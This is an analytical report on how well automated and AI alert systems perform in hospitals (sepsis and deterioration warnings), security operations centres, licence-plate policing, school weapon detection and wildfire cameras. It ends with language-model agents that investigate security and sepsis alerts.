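The table counts each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The median patient had 93 scores in Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, 21 to 35 scores crossed the threshold for every one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The range was 24 to 69 with a four-hour limit, and four to eight when sepsis at any later time in the stay counted.

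In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from Tufts Medical Center, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of counting on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model was running silently at the time. For the per-stay count, they used each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis, or from the whole stay if the patient did not develop sepsis. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.86, and there were about six false alerts for each true one.

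The per-prediction count covered each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. For each hour, the highest score from the previous two hours was checked against whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one.

Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday morning, on Tuesday afternoon and at 08:00 on Wednesday, and sepsis begins at noon on Wednesday. The per-stay count records one success, while the per-prediction count records two false alerts and one true alert, which is closer to what the staff would experience. Short stays also improve the per-stay results. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. The median stay for patients with sepsis was 6.8 days.

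Evaluating the model hour by hour also makes its task harder. Nearly three quarters of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, which is also when the model gives the most high scores, so pooling all hours raises the AUC. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour and averaged the results, so each patient's score was compared only with those of patients admitted equally long ago. That may be partly why their AUC was so much lower than the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found per prediction with a 12-hour limit. Another possible reason is that the Boston hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients.

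The right count depends on what the alert is for. If it puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the per-stay figures are a reasonable guide, provided they include alerts that came too early. If it calls a nurse to the bedside, the hospital needs to know how often sepsis follows the alert within hours.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, even 24 false alerts for each true one can be worthwhile. But a fifth alert about the same patient may prevent very little harm.

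### How silencing can hide a true alert

Wong and colleagues found that alerts were most frequent just after admission and then gradually declined. In a simulation, silencing each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one greatly reduced the total, but the remaining alerts still had a low positive predictive value (PPV).

When Tuttle and colleagues applied an eight-hour silence to the Boston data, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance. They suggest that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, blocked alerts closer to the event.

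Suppose the system pages a nurse at 01:00 and sepsis begins at 10:00. The page counts as false because sepsis began nine hours later and the study's limit is eight. The nurse examines the patient and finds nothing wrong. By 06:00 the score is high again, and a page then would give four hours' notice, but the system does not page again until 09:00, which leaves only an hour. With the 48-hour silence that CHARTwatch uses in Toronto, the nurse would get no second page before the sepsis began.

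An AUC of 0.53 may overstate the harm, though. If the system instead correctly pages staff about the patient for the first time at 06:00, it may send no more alerts before the sepsis begins at 10:00. An hourly count that treats silence as a low score would then record three misses, at 07:00, 08:00 and 09:00, even though the staff already knew about the patient and didn't need another alert.

A better test would replay old records with silencing applied and count only the pages that staff would have received. The hospital could then see how many pages were correct and for how many septic patients staff were paged in time for treatment. The same test could compare silences of different lengths, or a rule that ends the silence early if the score rises sharply.

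### Trials that counted deaths

CONCERN, an early warning system for hospital patients, looks for signs that nurses are worried. A patient's risk score may rise if a nurse takes vital signs every two hours when the ward requires them every six, or holds back a scheduled heart drug. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the system in 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). They showed the score to staff in a randomly chosen half of the units, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays.

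The score appeared as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. It didn't page anyone or open a pop-up. Staff could double-click the icon to see the reasons for the score and up to 72 hours of its history. The hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to a deteriorating patient, but they prepared staff with training sessions, posters and pocket cards (Rossetti, 2024, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*).

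After adjusting for differences between patients, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in the units that had CONCERN (95% confidence interval: 22% to 47%). The trial recorded 181 deaths in those units and 265 in the others, or about 5.5 and 9.5 per 1,000 stays. Stays were about 9% shorter based on the average lengths in the paper, although the figure in its abstract is 11.2%. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely, which makes sense if staff were acting on the warnings sooner. The trial detected no difference in cardiac arrests.

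This is strong evidence, but the analysis may overstate the effect. It followed each patient only until the first bad event, so if a patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and died there, the death did not count. Per 1,000 stays, the CONCERN units had about 1.8 more unplanned transfers and about four fewer deaths. Even if all the extra transferred patients had died, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain.

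An effect of end-of-life decisions is harder to rule out. The trial excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any bad event. If a red icon led doctors to discuss these orders more often, some patients who were expected to die would have been excluded from the CONCERN group, lowering its death rate without anyone living longer. The patients who remained in each group were similar in age and severity of illness, which makes a large distortion less likely.

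In another trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a model read patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned the responsible doctor if it predicted a high risk of death. The trial included 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the true reduction in the hazard of death could be as large as 30% or as small as 1%.

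Most of the benefit was in patients with high-risk ECGs, as one would expect if the alerts were working. These patients received more intensive care if their doctors got the alert. In this subgroup, 0.2% of patients with alerts died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of those without. Chance probably explains part of this large difference, since few patients died.

A later ECG trial of 13,631 inpatients in Taiwan found that AI alerts had no effect on deaths (Tsai and colleagues, 2025, described in Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*). The system alerted doctors when a patient's heart was probably pumping weakly. New diagnoses of the condition rose from 1.1% to 1.5% of patients, but 30-day mortality was 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without it, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.00. Thirty days may be too short for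 a new diagnosis to affect survival. Taj and colleagues also judge this trial to be at high risk of bias, partly because its researchers changed the definition of the main outcome and the follow-up period.

### Faster antibiotics

The randomised sepsis trials in the review by Taj and colleagues were too small to measure an effect on deaths, so they mainly measured how quickly patients were treated. In a Thai emergency department, Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) compared an AI alert on a shared staff screen with a conventional rule-based alert. They assigned each shift to one of the two alerts and analysed 574 patients with sepsis. With the AI alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60.1% with the conventional alert.

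The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46, though *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a dramatic improvement. There was little room to improve, because the department was already fast and the control group also had an alert. Staff knew which alert was in use, which may have affected how quickly they worked.

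Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in 598 patients at a US emergency department. Their system put a flag in the patient's record and sent an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Over the next 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. The model was a logistic regression, the same type as Epic's first version, so a fairly simple model can help if its alerts reach someone who can speed up treatment. The trial can't separate the pharmacist's contribution from the flag's, because patients got both or neither.

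### Comparisons without random assignment

TREWS, a sepsis alert system at five US hospitals, prompts a clinician to confirm each alert. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had identified before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7% after adjustment.

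All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt responses with slow or absent ones. Clinicians may have responded sooner to patients with an obvious infection, who are also easier to treat, or on better-staffed shifts, when care is also better in other ways. Either would make prompt confirmation look more useful than it was. Clinicians may also have responded fastest to the sickest patients, which would make it look less useful. The study adjusted for differences that the hospitals recorded, but busy shifts and puzzling symptoms are hard to record. Taj and colleagues judge the study to be at serious risk of bias.

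The evidence for Kaiser Permanente's system, in which remote nurses check each alert, is more convincing. Escobar and colleagues (2020) used its gradual introduction at 19 hospitals as a natural experiment. They compared 15,487 stays that reached the alert threshold at hospitals where the system was operating with 28,462 at hospitals where it had not yet started. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the system. Because the same rule selected patients in both groups, how quickly clinicians responded could not affect which group a patient was in. The hospitals that started first may still have differed from the others, for instance by having better rapid response teams.

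Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a sepsis model that withholds an alert if a patient's data differ too much from the cases it learned from. After two emergency departments introduced it, the sepsis death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than a forecast based on the earlier period, a relative fall of 17%. The forecast allowed for season, patient numbers and how ill the patients were. The study had no comparison hospital over the same months, so another improvement in care could explain some of the fall. The same doubt applies to the 26% drop in unanticipated deaths reported in Toronto.

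Pooling more studies does not remove these problems. In *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024) combined 18 studies that reported deaths and found that mortality was 19% lower with an alert system (risk ratio 0.81). Only one of the 22 studies in their review, the trial by Tarabichi and colleagues, was randomised. In the others, staff may have begun to recognise milder cases once they had an alert, which would lower the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis even if the alert saved no lives.

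Much of this evidence comes from alerts that didn't use AI. In ten of the 22 studies, people raised the alert by conventional means, including a triage procedure in two Swedish studies, a pharmacist-led scheme in Australia, and screening by ambulance crews in the United States. The other 12 used electronic alerts, but that category covers any automated alert, including those based on fixed rules, so the risk ratio of 0.81 is not an estimate of the effect of AI alerts.

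Kim and colleagues conclude that electronic alerts were more strongly associated with lower mortality than other alerts. The risk ratios were 0.78 for electronic alerts and 0.86 for the others, and only the first was statistically significant. However, the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some findings are also less encouraging than the pooled result. The largest of the studies that reported deaths, by Berger and colleagues (2010), found that a computerised alert increased testing for lactate but did not reduce mortality. An earlier meta-analysis by Joshi and colleagues, covering 16 studies in emergency departments and general wards, found no significant reduction in deaths either. Taj and colleagues warn that hospitals may be less likely to publish evaluations of systems that failed, so the published studies probably make alerts look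 better than they are.

### What the helpful systems have in common

| System | How staff learned of the risk | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Coloured icon on the patient list | Randomly assigned units | Risk of death 35.6% lower |
| ECG warning of death | Message to the responsible doctor | Randomly assigned patients | Risk of death within 90 days 17% lower |
| ECG warning of a weak heart | On-screen alert to the attending doctor | Assigned by medical record number | No change in deaths within 30 days |
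| Thai sepsis alert | Shared staff screen | Randomly assigned shifts | Antibiotics 4 minutes sooner |
| Sepsis alert with pharmacist | Flag in the record and message to a pharmacist | Randomly assigned patients | Antibiotics 42 minutes sooner |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse, then rapid response team | Hospitals with and without the system | Deaths within 30 days 16% lower |
| COMPOSER | Message that a nurse had to acknowledge | Before and after introduction | Sepsis deaths 17% lower |
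| TREWS | Alert that a clinician had to confirm | Prompt and slow responses | Deaths 18.7% lower |

Accuracy does not explain the pattern well. The Thai model had an AUC of 0.93 and saved four minutes, while a logistic regression with a pharmacist saved 42 minutes. COMPOSER's PPV of 20% was within the range Wong and colleagues found for Epic's second version, although at that PPV COMPOSER caught 80% of cases and Epic's model caught 60%.

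Several of the systems that seem to have helped sent few alerts and gave someone a specific task. COMPOSER sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses dismissed fewer than 6% without acknowledging them. Patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse acknowledged the alert by choosing the option to tell a doctor immediately. Nurses may have chosen that option for the clearest cases, so this doesn't prove that telling a doctor sped up treatment, but it fits the results from Kaiser and from the trial with the pharmacist.

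CONCERN had the largest reduction in deaths in the table, but it doesn't fit this explanation because it interrupted nobody and came with no new protocol. It may have reduced deaths by giving doctors information that the nurses already had. A nurse who checks a patient more often than the rules require knows that something may be wrong, but a doctor looking at a list of 20 names doesn't. Rossetti and colleagues also report that CONCERN can identify deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other systems. That leaves enough time for staff to find out about a patient when they next open the list. An icon on the list would be a poor way to warn of sepsis that will begin within the hour, because staff might not see it in time.

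The comparison with the Epic models is incomplete because the Epic validations measured detection, and none compared deaths with and without the alerts. Version 1's late warnings make a large benefit unlikely in the Houston emergency departments. Version 2 could be saving lives at some hospitals and wasting nurses' time at others, but its accuracy figures alone can't show which hospitals benefit.

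The trials also provide little evidence about harm. In the nine studies that Taj and colleagues reviewed, which do not include CONCERN, no research team had planned to measure adverse effects such as unnecessary antibiotics or alert fatigue. CONCERN's extra transfers probably helped some patients, but they also used intensive care beds that other patients may have needed.

Each trial tested a model together with its display, the staff's training and their response to alerts. To find out which part matters, researchers could randomly split a hospital's units into two halves, sending the same model's alerts to the usual ward staff in one half and to a dedicated nurse or pharmacist in the other. Without such a trial, a hospital that buys only the software has no good reason to expect the results that other hospitals achieved with extra staff.

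## How well do AI alerts work in security, policing and fire detection?

A hospital can usually tell within days whether an alert was right by whether the patient deteriorates. In other fields, people can disagree about what counts as a correct alert. For example, analysts in security operations centres (SOCs) often receive alerts that accurately describe what happened but waste their time.

### What analysts mean by a false alarm

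Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centers (SOCs). The figure in the title is one lead analyst's remark, not a measurement. The analyst said that 99% of the team's alarms were false, but that the team still had to look at them. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, one reported that about one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another reported that 50 in 200 were legitimate.

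Most of the alarms behind the 99% were what another interviewee called benign triggers, where a rule correctly detects the activity it was written for, but the activity is legitimate. For instance, many companies knowingly run old versions of Java, and a rule that looks for vulnerable Java finds all of them. One SOC had a customer that apparently sold a fold-down "drop table". Because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, every sale set off an alert, and the analysts felt they couldn't turn the rule off.

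A better detector can reduce false alarms in the narrow sense, but reducing benign triggers takes knowledge of the organisation. One team traced a burst of unusual traffic to a security tool that colleagues had installed without telling them. The networking team at the next desks hadn't known about it either.

Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so these complaints are mainly about fixed rules. A trained model would probably have flagged the new tool's traffic too, since the traffic was unusual and the data didn't show why.

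### Four years of alerts at one centre

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering April 2018 to July 2022. These alerts also came from fixed rules. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day and had a security team of nine. If all nine had worked every day and done nothing else, they would have had between 2 and 11 seconds for each alert. From 2020, a router handled some of the alerts automatically by blocking the addresses involved.

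About 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a successful attack. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers. An alert about a failed attack is a correct detection, but there are too many of these for anyone to act on most of them.

The 0.01% figure is based on alerts, and a single attack can produce many of them. In November 2021 an intruder got into one of the centre's servers through a badly configured database, then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. The incident produced about 1,100 alerts, nearly all of them about what the server did after the break-in rather than the break-in itself. Hospital studies have the same problem when they count hourly predictions instead of patients.

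Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks on the centre in the period. Sensitivity was therefore at most 64%, although 11 attacks are too few for a precise estimate, and the study did not include the centre's other sources of alerts. Yang and colleagues also warn against generalising from one research centre, whose network is unusually open to outsiders.

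### AI that filters other systems' alerts

Much of the AI in security operations suppresses, prioritizes or groups alerts that older tools have already produced. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 publications on such systems and examines 87 of them closely. Only nine of the 87 used real alert data or a working security operations center. 65 relied on public benchmarks or detailed simulations, and 13 had only limited, synthetic or no quantitative evidence. The survey concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than their validation in operation.

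Some field results are impressive. DeepCASE, a system published in 2022, groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. It cut analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. A screening system tested at one company in 2021 kept 99.6% of the most critical alerts, with a false alarm rate of 0.001%. A later system by some of the same researchers cut false alarms by 53%.

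However, the nine field studies provide limited independent evidence. Only two, including DeepCASE, are peer-reviewed tests of a system by people unconnected with the survey. Four more are peer-reviewed tests that share authors with the survey, which discloses this. Another two concern language-model assistants, and one of these is Microsoft's unblinded trial of its own product. The last is the measurement by Yang and colleagues, which did not test any AI.

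Benchmark results are a poor guide to how well a filter will work in a real security operations centre (SOC). About two thirds of the filtering studies used a pair of public datasets that contain network traffic records but no alerts or analysts' decisions. Benchmarks also tend to label everything as malicious or benign. Yang and colleagues knew of none that modelled failed attacks and benign triggers, which together made up at least 76% of the alerts at the Illinois centre. A filter can therefore do well on a benchmark without being tested on the cases it will handle most often. Buyers also can't assume that a filter trained in one SOC will work in another, because only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment.

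If a filter removed 90% of the Illinois centre's alerts without losing any linked to a successful attack, 2,400 alerts a day would remain at the low end of the range, and each of the nine analysts would have just under two minutes per alert. That would be an improvement, but only about one alert in 1,000 would be linked to a successful attack. The four attacks that the network alerts could not reveal would still go undetected, because a filter can only remove alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites earlier researchers who call such filters "end of pipe" solutions, and focuses instead on writing less noisy detection rules.

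Unlike diseases, attackers also adapt to the systems that detect them. An intruder who knows how a filter works can try to make an attack resemble the alerts that the filter suppresses. Ndichu and colleagues found few studies that tested for this. Overloaded analysts can create the same weakness when they write rules that suppress a whole class of alerts, because they then won't see anything an attacker does within that class.

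### Oakland's licence-plate alerts

Police in Oakland, California, use about 290 cameras from the company Flock Safety to photograph passing vehicles, and software compares the licence plates with hotlists of vehicles that police are looking for. According to the police department's annual report, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the system made 638.7 million plate reads in 2025 and produced 1,099,837 alerts, or one for every 580 reads and about 3,000 a day.

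| Type of alert | Alerts in 2025 | Alerts per day | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen plate | 620,331 | 1,700 | Switched off |
| Stolen vehicle | 33,235 | 91 | Switched off |
| Vehicle linked to a felony | 3,779 | 10 | Officers search the area, sometimes with a helicopter |
| Oakland's own lists | 111,587 | 306 | Ranges from stopping the vehicle to noting where it was |
| Other agencies' lists | 330,905 | 907 | Other agencies do not always tell Oakland the outcome |

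For two of these types the report prints conflicting figures, and the table uses the ones that add up to the total.

The two types that Oakland switched off made up 59% of all alerts. The department says it cannot respond to them given its staffing and the number of emergency calls. If officers had spent ten minutes on each, the work would have taken almost 300 hours a day. When the department wrote its report in April 2026, Flock was still developing a way to turn these alerts on only at quiet times.

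Origo, a Hungarian news site, describes the alerts as false alarms, but also explains that each camera sends its own alert when the same stolen car drives across the city. Repeated alerts about a car that really is stolen are correct, though annoying. According to Carscoops (2026), critics quoted in local reporting also said that one car can set off repeated alerts for days or weeks.

Flock Safety's public page for the city, *Oakland CA PD*, lists 92,964 alerts and 1.45 million vehicles for one 30-day period. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many were repeat alerts for the same vehicle. If the page counts each vehicle once, and the cameras made about as many reads in that period as in an average month of 2025, they read the average vehicle about 37 times. If wanted vehicles pass the cameras as often as others do, the alerts concerned only about 2,500 vehicles, which may still be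 more than Oakland can pursue.

Silencing repeat alerts, as hospitals do, would not work well here because a car, unlike a hospital patient, keeps moving, and only the latest alert helps an officer find it. A better design would keep one open case for each car, update its location without interrupting anyone, and alert an officer only when one is free and nearby. Under Oakland's cruder solution, police no longer respond to a stolen car unless it is also on another list, even if it passes close to an idle patrol.

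According to Origo, Flock's head responded that police forces with limited resources struggle to handle the alerts. This is consistent with the department's own account. But Carscoops points out that helping officers do more with less is one of the main selling points of such cameras, so they are supposed to suit forces that are short of staff.

Some of the remaining alerts have been useful. One led Oakland officers to a car linked to a shooting in Berkeley, and after a pursuit they arrested two people and found three firearms. Another helped them find a carjacked vehicle from Richmond. But these cases don't show what share of alerts lead to anything. Each agency records its enforcement actions in a part of the software called Success Stories and cannot see other agencies' entries, so Oakland cannot find out what most of the 330,905 alerts its cameras produced for other agencies in 2025 led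 to.

### When the plate is right and the list is wrong

Los Angeles has better records of what happened after an alert. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the city's cameras read license plates 210.6 million times. About 1,500 police cars have a plate reader built into their dashboard video system. Alerts from these readers led officers to recover stolen vehicles 337 times, or five or six times a day across the city. Sixty-eight alerts led to 74 arrests, and nine led to pursuits.

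In another 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly but found that the vehicle was not stolen. Of the 498 alerts that ended in a recovery or this way, 32% were therefore wrong about the car. The overall PPV may be quite different, because officers took no action on some alerts and the department does not fully document what they did after others.

Out-of-date lists are a likely cause of these errors. A vehicle stays on the state's list until the force that entered it removes it, so an owner who gets a stolen car back may drive it while it is still listed as stolen. Entries that Los Angeles officers add to their own list expire after three days. An expiry date prevents stale entries but also removes vehicles that are still missing, so it would be safer to ask the force that made the entry to renew it.

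A more accurate camera would not help these 161 drivers, because each alert was a correct match that led to the wrong conclusion, like a benign trigger in a SOC. A test of the camera alone would count all 161 alerts as successes.

The alert also doesn't immediately show why a plate is on the list, so officers have to look up the reason on the patrol car's computer. They often make what the department calls a high-risk stop, with back-up, air support and a supervisor, and order the driver out of the vehicle. Roughly one in ten patrol cars also has a roof-mounted reader and can produce two alerts at once for the same plate. An officer could mistake the second for independent confirmation, although both systems compare plates with the same lists.

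### Scanners at the door and guns out of view

Schools use AI to look for weapons in two main ways. Entrance scanners check people and bags, and camera software searches video for a visible gun.

Entrance scanners in Baltimore City reportedly alert on about 30% of some 14,000 daily entries, or about 4,200 times a day. Nearly everyone who enters is unarmed, so the false alarm rate must also be about 30%. Even if the scanners caught every weapon, an alert would multiply the odds of a weapon by only about 3.3 (1/0.3). If one entry in 10,000 involved a weapon, about one alert in 3,000 would involve one.

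A bag search can make up for such a weak alert if staff do it properly every time. At one minute each, 4,200 searches a day take 70 hours of staff time and 70 hours of pupils' time. The greater danger is that staff who have found thousands of harmless objects begin to glance into bags instead of searching them. The school would then find fewer weapons even though the scanner's sensitivity had not changed.

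Camera software does not require people to queue at the door, but it can only detect a gun that is visible to a camera. In January 2025, Omnilert's software did not detect the gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the company says that the gun was not visible to the camera and that no vision-based system could have detected it. This is the vendor's own account, but it is true that a camera cannot see a gun inside a bag, under a jacket, round a corner or in a room without a camera.

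A gun can also be in view but too small to recognise. Suppose a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a space 20 metres across. A pistol 20 centimetres long is about 19 pixels long in the picture, and a hand hides part of it. If the picture covers 40 metres, the pistol is about 10 pixels long. Poor light and movement reduce the detail further.

A school should therefore ask whether a claimed sensitivity refers to visible guns or to attacks. In an invented example, software detects 95% of clearly visible guns, but attackers show a gun to a camera before the first shot in only half of attacks. The software then gives advance warning of at most 47.5% of attacks. Better image recognition would not give advance warning of the other half. Scanners at entrances might detect some of those guns, but only if the attackers use those entrances.

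### Smoke on the horizon

Wildfire detection software searches images from cameras on towers and hilltops for smoke, and a dispatcher looks at each detection before sending a crew. A ridge can hide a fire until the smoke rises above the ridge. Fog, dust and low cloud can resemble smoke.

A hypothetical camera network shows why this human check is so valuable. A thousand cameras each take one image a minute, or 1.44 million images a day in total. If the software wrongly reports smoke in one image in 10,000, it raises 144 false alarms a day. If it also finds ten real fires, its PPV is about 6%. Sending an engine to every alert would be impractical. But if a dispatcher needs 30 seconds to judge an image, checking all 154 alerts takes 77 minutes, spread over the day. The dispatcher can also look at the same place from a second camera or wait for the next image, since smoke from a growing fire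 should spread.

Waiting for a dispatcher to confirm an alert uses up some of the warning time. If the software detects a fire five minutes before the first emergency call and the dispatcher takes three minutes to confirm it, the crew gains two minutes. An agency that reports how many fires its cameras found before anyone called should compare the time of the first call with the time it sent a crew. It should also report how many fires callers found first and how many false alarms dispatchers had to check. Without those figures, a count of early detections shows only the system's successes.

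### What a check costs, and who bears a false alert

| Alert | How someone checks it | When the truth is known | Who bears a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | An analyst examines logs and asks colleagues | Sometimes the same day, sometimes weeks later | Analysts, who have less time for real attacks |
| Wanted licence plate | An officer looks up the plate and may stop the car | At the stop, or never if nobody responds | The driver |
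| Entrance scanner | Staff search a bag | Within a minute or so | The pupil and everyone in the queue |
| Gun on camera | Someone looks at the image | Within seconds if the image is clear | The person whom police confront |
| Wildfire smoke | A dispatcher looks at more images | Usually within minutes | Dispatchers, and fire crews if the check fails |

Network intrusions are the hardest of these to check. At the Illinois centre, analysts detected 66% of successful attacks on the day they happened, but the investigation afterwards took an average of 53 days. An analyst who dismisses a true alert may not find out for weeks, if ever, and so gets little feedback to learn from. The scanner operator learns whether an alert was right after almost every search, but learns about a weapon the scanner missed only if someone uses or finds it.

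A quick check of an alert only helps if people wait for the result before starting a major response. At Kenwood High School, Omnilert's software raised an alert over a crisp packet. The alert was cancelled, but armed police still searched a student.

A check on an alert must be able to expose the error that caused it. Los Angeles requires officers to try to verify a license plate alert before they stop a car. Looking at the plate again catches a misread letter. If the database entry is out of date, searching the same database again won't reveal that, but calling the registered owner or the police force that reported the theft might. Similarly, a dispatcher can check a fire alert by looking at the hillside from a second camera, because fog on the first camera's lens won't appear in the second image.

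Police departments that choose which alerts to act on may count only their own lost time as the harm from a false one. Suppose a wrongful stop does the police 1 unit of harm and a missed stolen car does 20. By the cost rule, officers should stop a car when the chance that it is stolen is above 1/21, or about 5%. If being ordered out of a car by armed officers does the driver 10 units of harm, a wrongful stop does 11 in all, and the threshold rises to 11/31, or about 35%. When the chance is between 5% and 35%, a stop looks worthwhile to the department only because the driver bears most of the harm from a wrongful one.

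## What changes when a language model decides what is worth an alert?

Checking an alert often takes longer than raising it. An analyst who gets a warning about a login has to look up the account, the computer and what happened before and after. A language model can now do some of this work before the system alerts anyone. The people who run the system describe what matters in ordinary language, and the model searches the records and alerts someone or closes the case.

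### Criteria in ordinary language

The fixed rule flagged every sale of a "drop table" because the product's name is also a database command used in attacks. With a language model, someone who knows the business but can't program can write the exception as an instruction: "Ignore 'drop table' when it is the name of a product in a customer's order." The same person can correct the instruction that afternoon.

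*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDA, a system instructed that missing an attack is substantially worse than escalating a harmless event. AIDA may close an alert only if the evidence provides a harmless explanation for the activity, or if the alert itself contains no sign of attackers' tools or unusual behaviour. Finding no further evidence of an attack is not enough to close the alert.

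But "substantially more" leaves the model to fill in how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and nobody can look up the ratio it used. By the cost rule, the system should alert above a 20% chance of an attack if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and above 2% if it is 50 times as bad. The practical way to find out which threshold the model applies is to run the instruction on old cases with known outcomes and count the alerts and misses. Changing the wording can move the threshold, so new wording needs the same test.

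### One login, from event to dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues describe a case that starts with one line in a mail server's log, showing that the user rebecca.blake has logged in from an address inside the organisation. A monitoring rule turns every such login into a low-severity alert.

The model searches for the account's other activity and finds seven successful logins from the same address in three minutes. It concludes that this is too fast for a person and looks like a script misusing the account. It proposes escalating the alert, with a stated confidence of 95%.

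A second instance of the model receives the evidence and the proposed decision, but not the reasoning behind it. It returns the objection that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that a mail program that keeps reconnecting would leave the same pattern. A third instance checks the proposal and the objection against the evidence. It can order another round of searches, but here it closes the alert, which is correct because the login was harmless.

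All 433 alerts of this type in the test were harmless, so a rule that ignored them would have done just as well. The investigation is worth doing only if someone uses a stolen password to log in in the future.

### Why investigation can do what a threshold cannot

Suppose 10 of 1,000 login alerts are attacks, and all the alerts look alike. Moving the threshold can't help, because it lets through either all of them or none. Now suppose a search of the previous hour finds a burst of failed logins in 80% of attacks and 2% of harmless cases. Escalating only the alerts with such a burst sends an analyst 8 attacks and about 20 harmless logins. This raises the positive predictive value (PPV) from 1% to 29% but misses two attacks. Like taking another reading on a hospital ward, the search adds information that was not in the original alert, but it doesn't require waiting for the situation to get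 worse.

The best clinical example is a new version of COMPOSER, the sepsis model from San Diego, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the original risk score and adds a language model for uncertain cases only. A score above 0.75 always triggers an alert. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model checks the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it, and a conventional probability calculation ranks the possible diagnoses. The system alerts if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

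In a silent live test on 754 emergency visits, adding the language model left sensitivity at 70.8% and raised positive predictive value (PPV) from 25.1% to 58.2%. The real gain is probably smaller. The system alerts whenever sepsis ranks in the top five, but the study counted an alert about a patient without sepsis as false only if sepsis ranked first. The PPV therefore leaves out some false alerts that nurses would have received.

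The researchers also asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis. On older records, sensitivity fell to 34.4% and PPV to 35.1%. The model was much more useful for finding facts in the notes than for making the final judgement.

### When a search finds nothing

An agent that chooses its own searches can also choose poor ones. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, and gave 1,247 alerts to five common designs of language-model agent. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The table shows three of these agents, with AIDA and a simple rule for comparison. Some counts are calculated from the published rates.

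| Method | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
| A few searches, then a decision | 91 | about 1 |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 122 | about 3 |
| Investigation, then self-checking questions | 158 | about 69 |
| AIDA | 7 | about 12 |
| Escalate every alert from two web-error rules | 5 | 0 |

The five designs often treated an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless. One of them dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. But an empty result is strong evidence only if the search would probably have found traces of an attack. Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being an attack, and a search finds suspicious records in 5% of harmless cases. If the search would find them in 95% of attacks, finding nothing lowers the chance of an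 attack to 0.6%. If the agent searches the wrong hour and would find them in 30% of attacks, the chance falls only to 7.6%.

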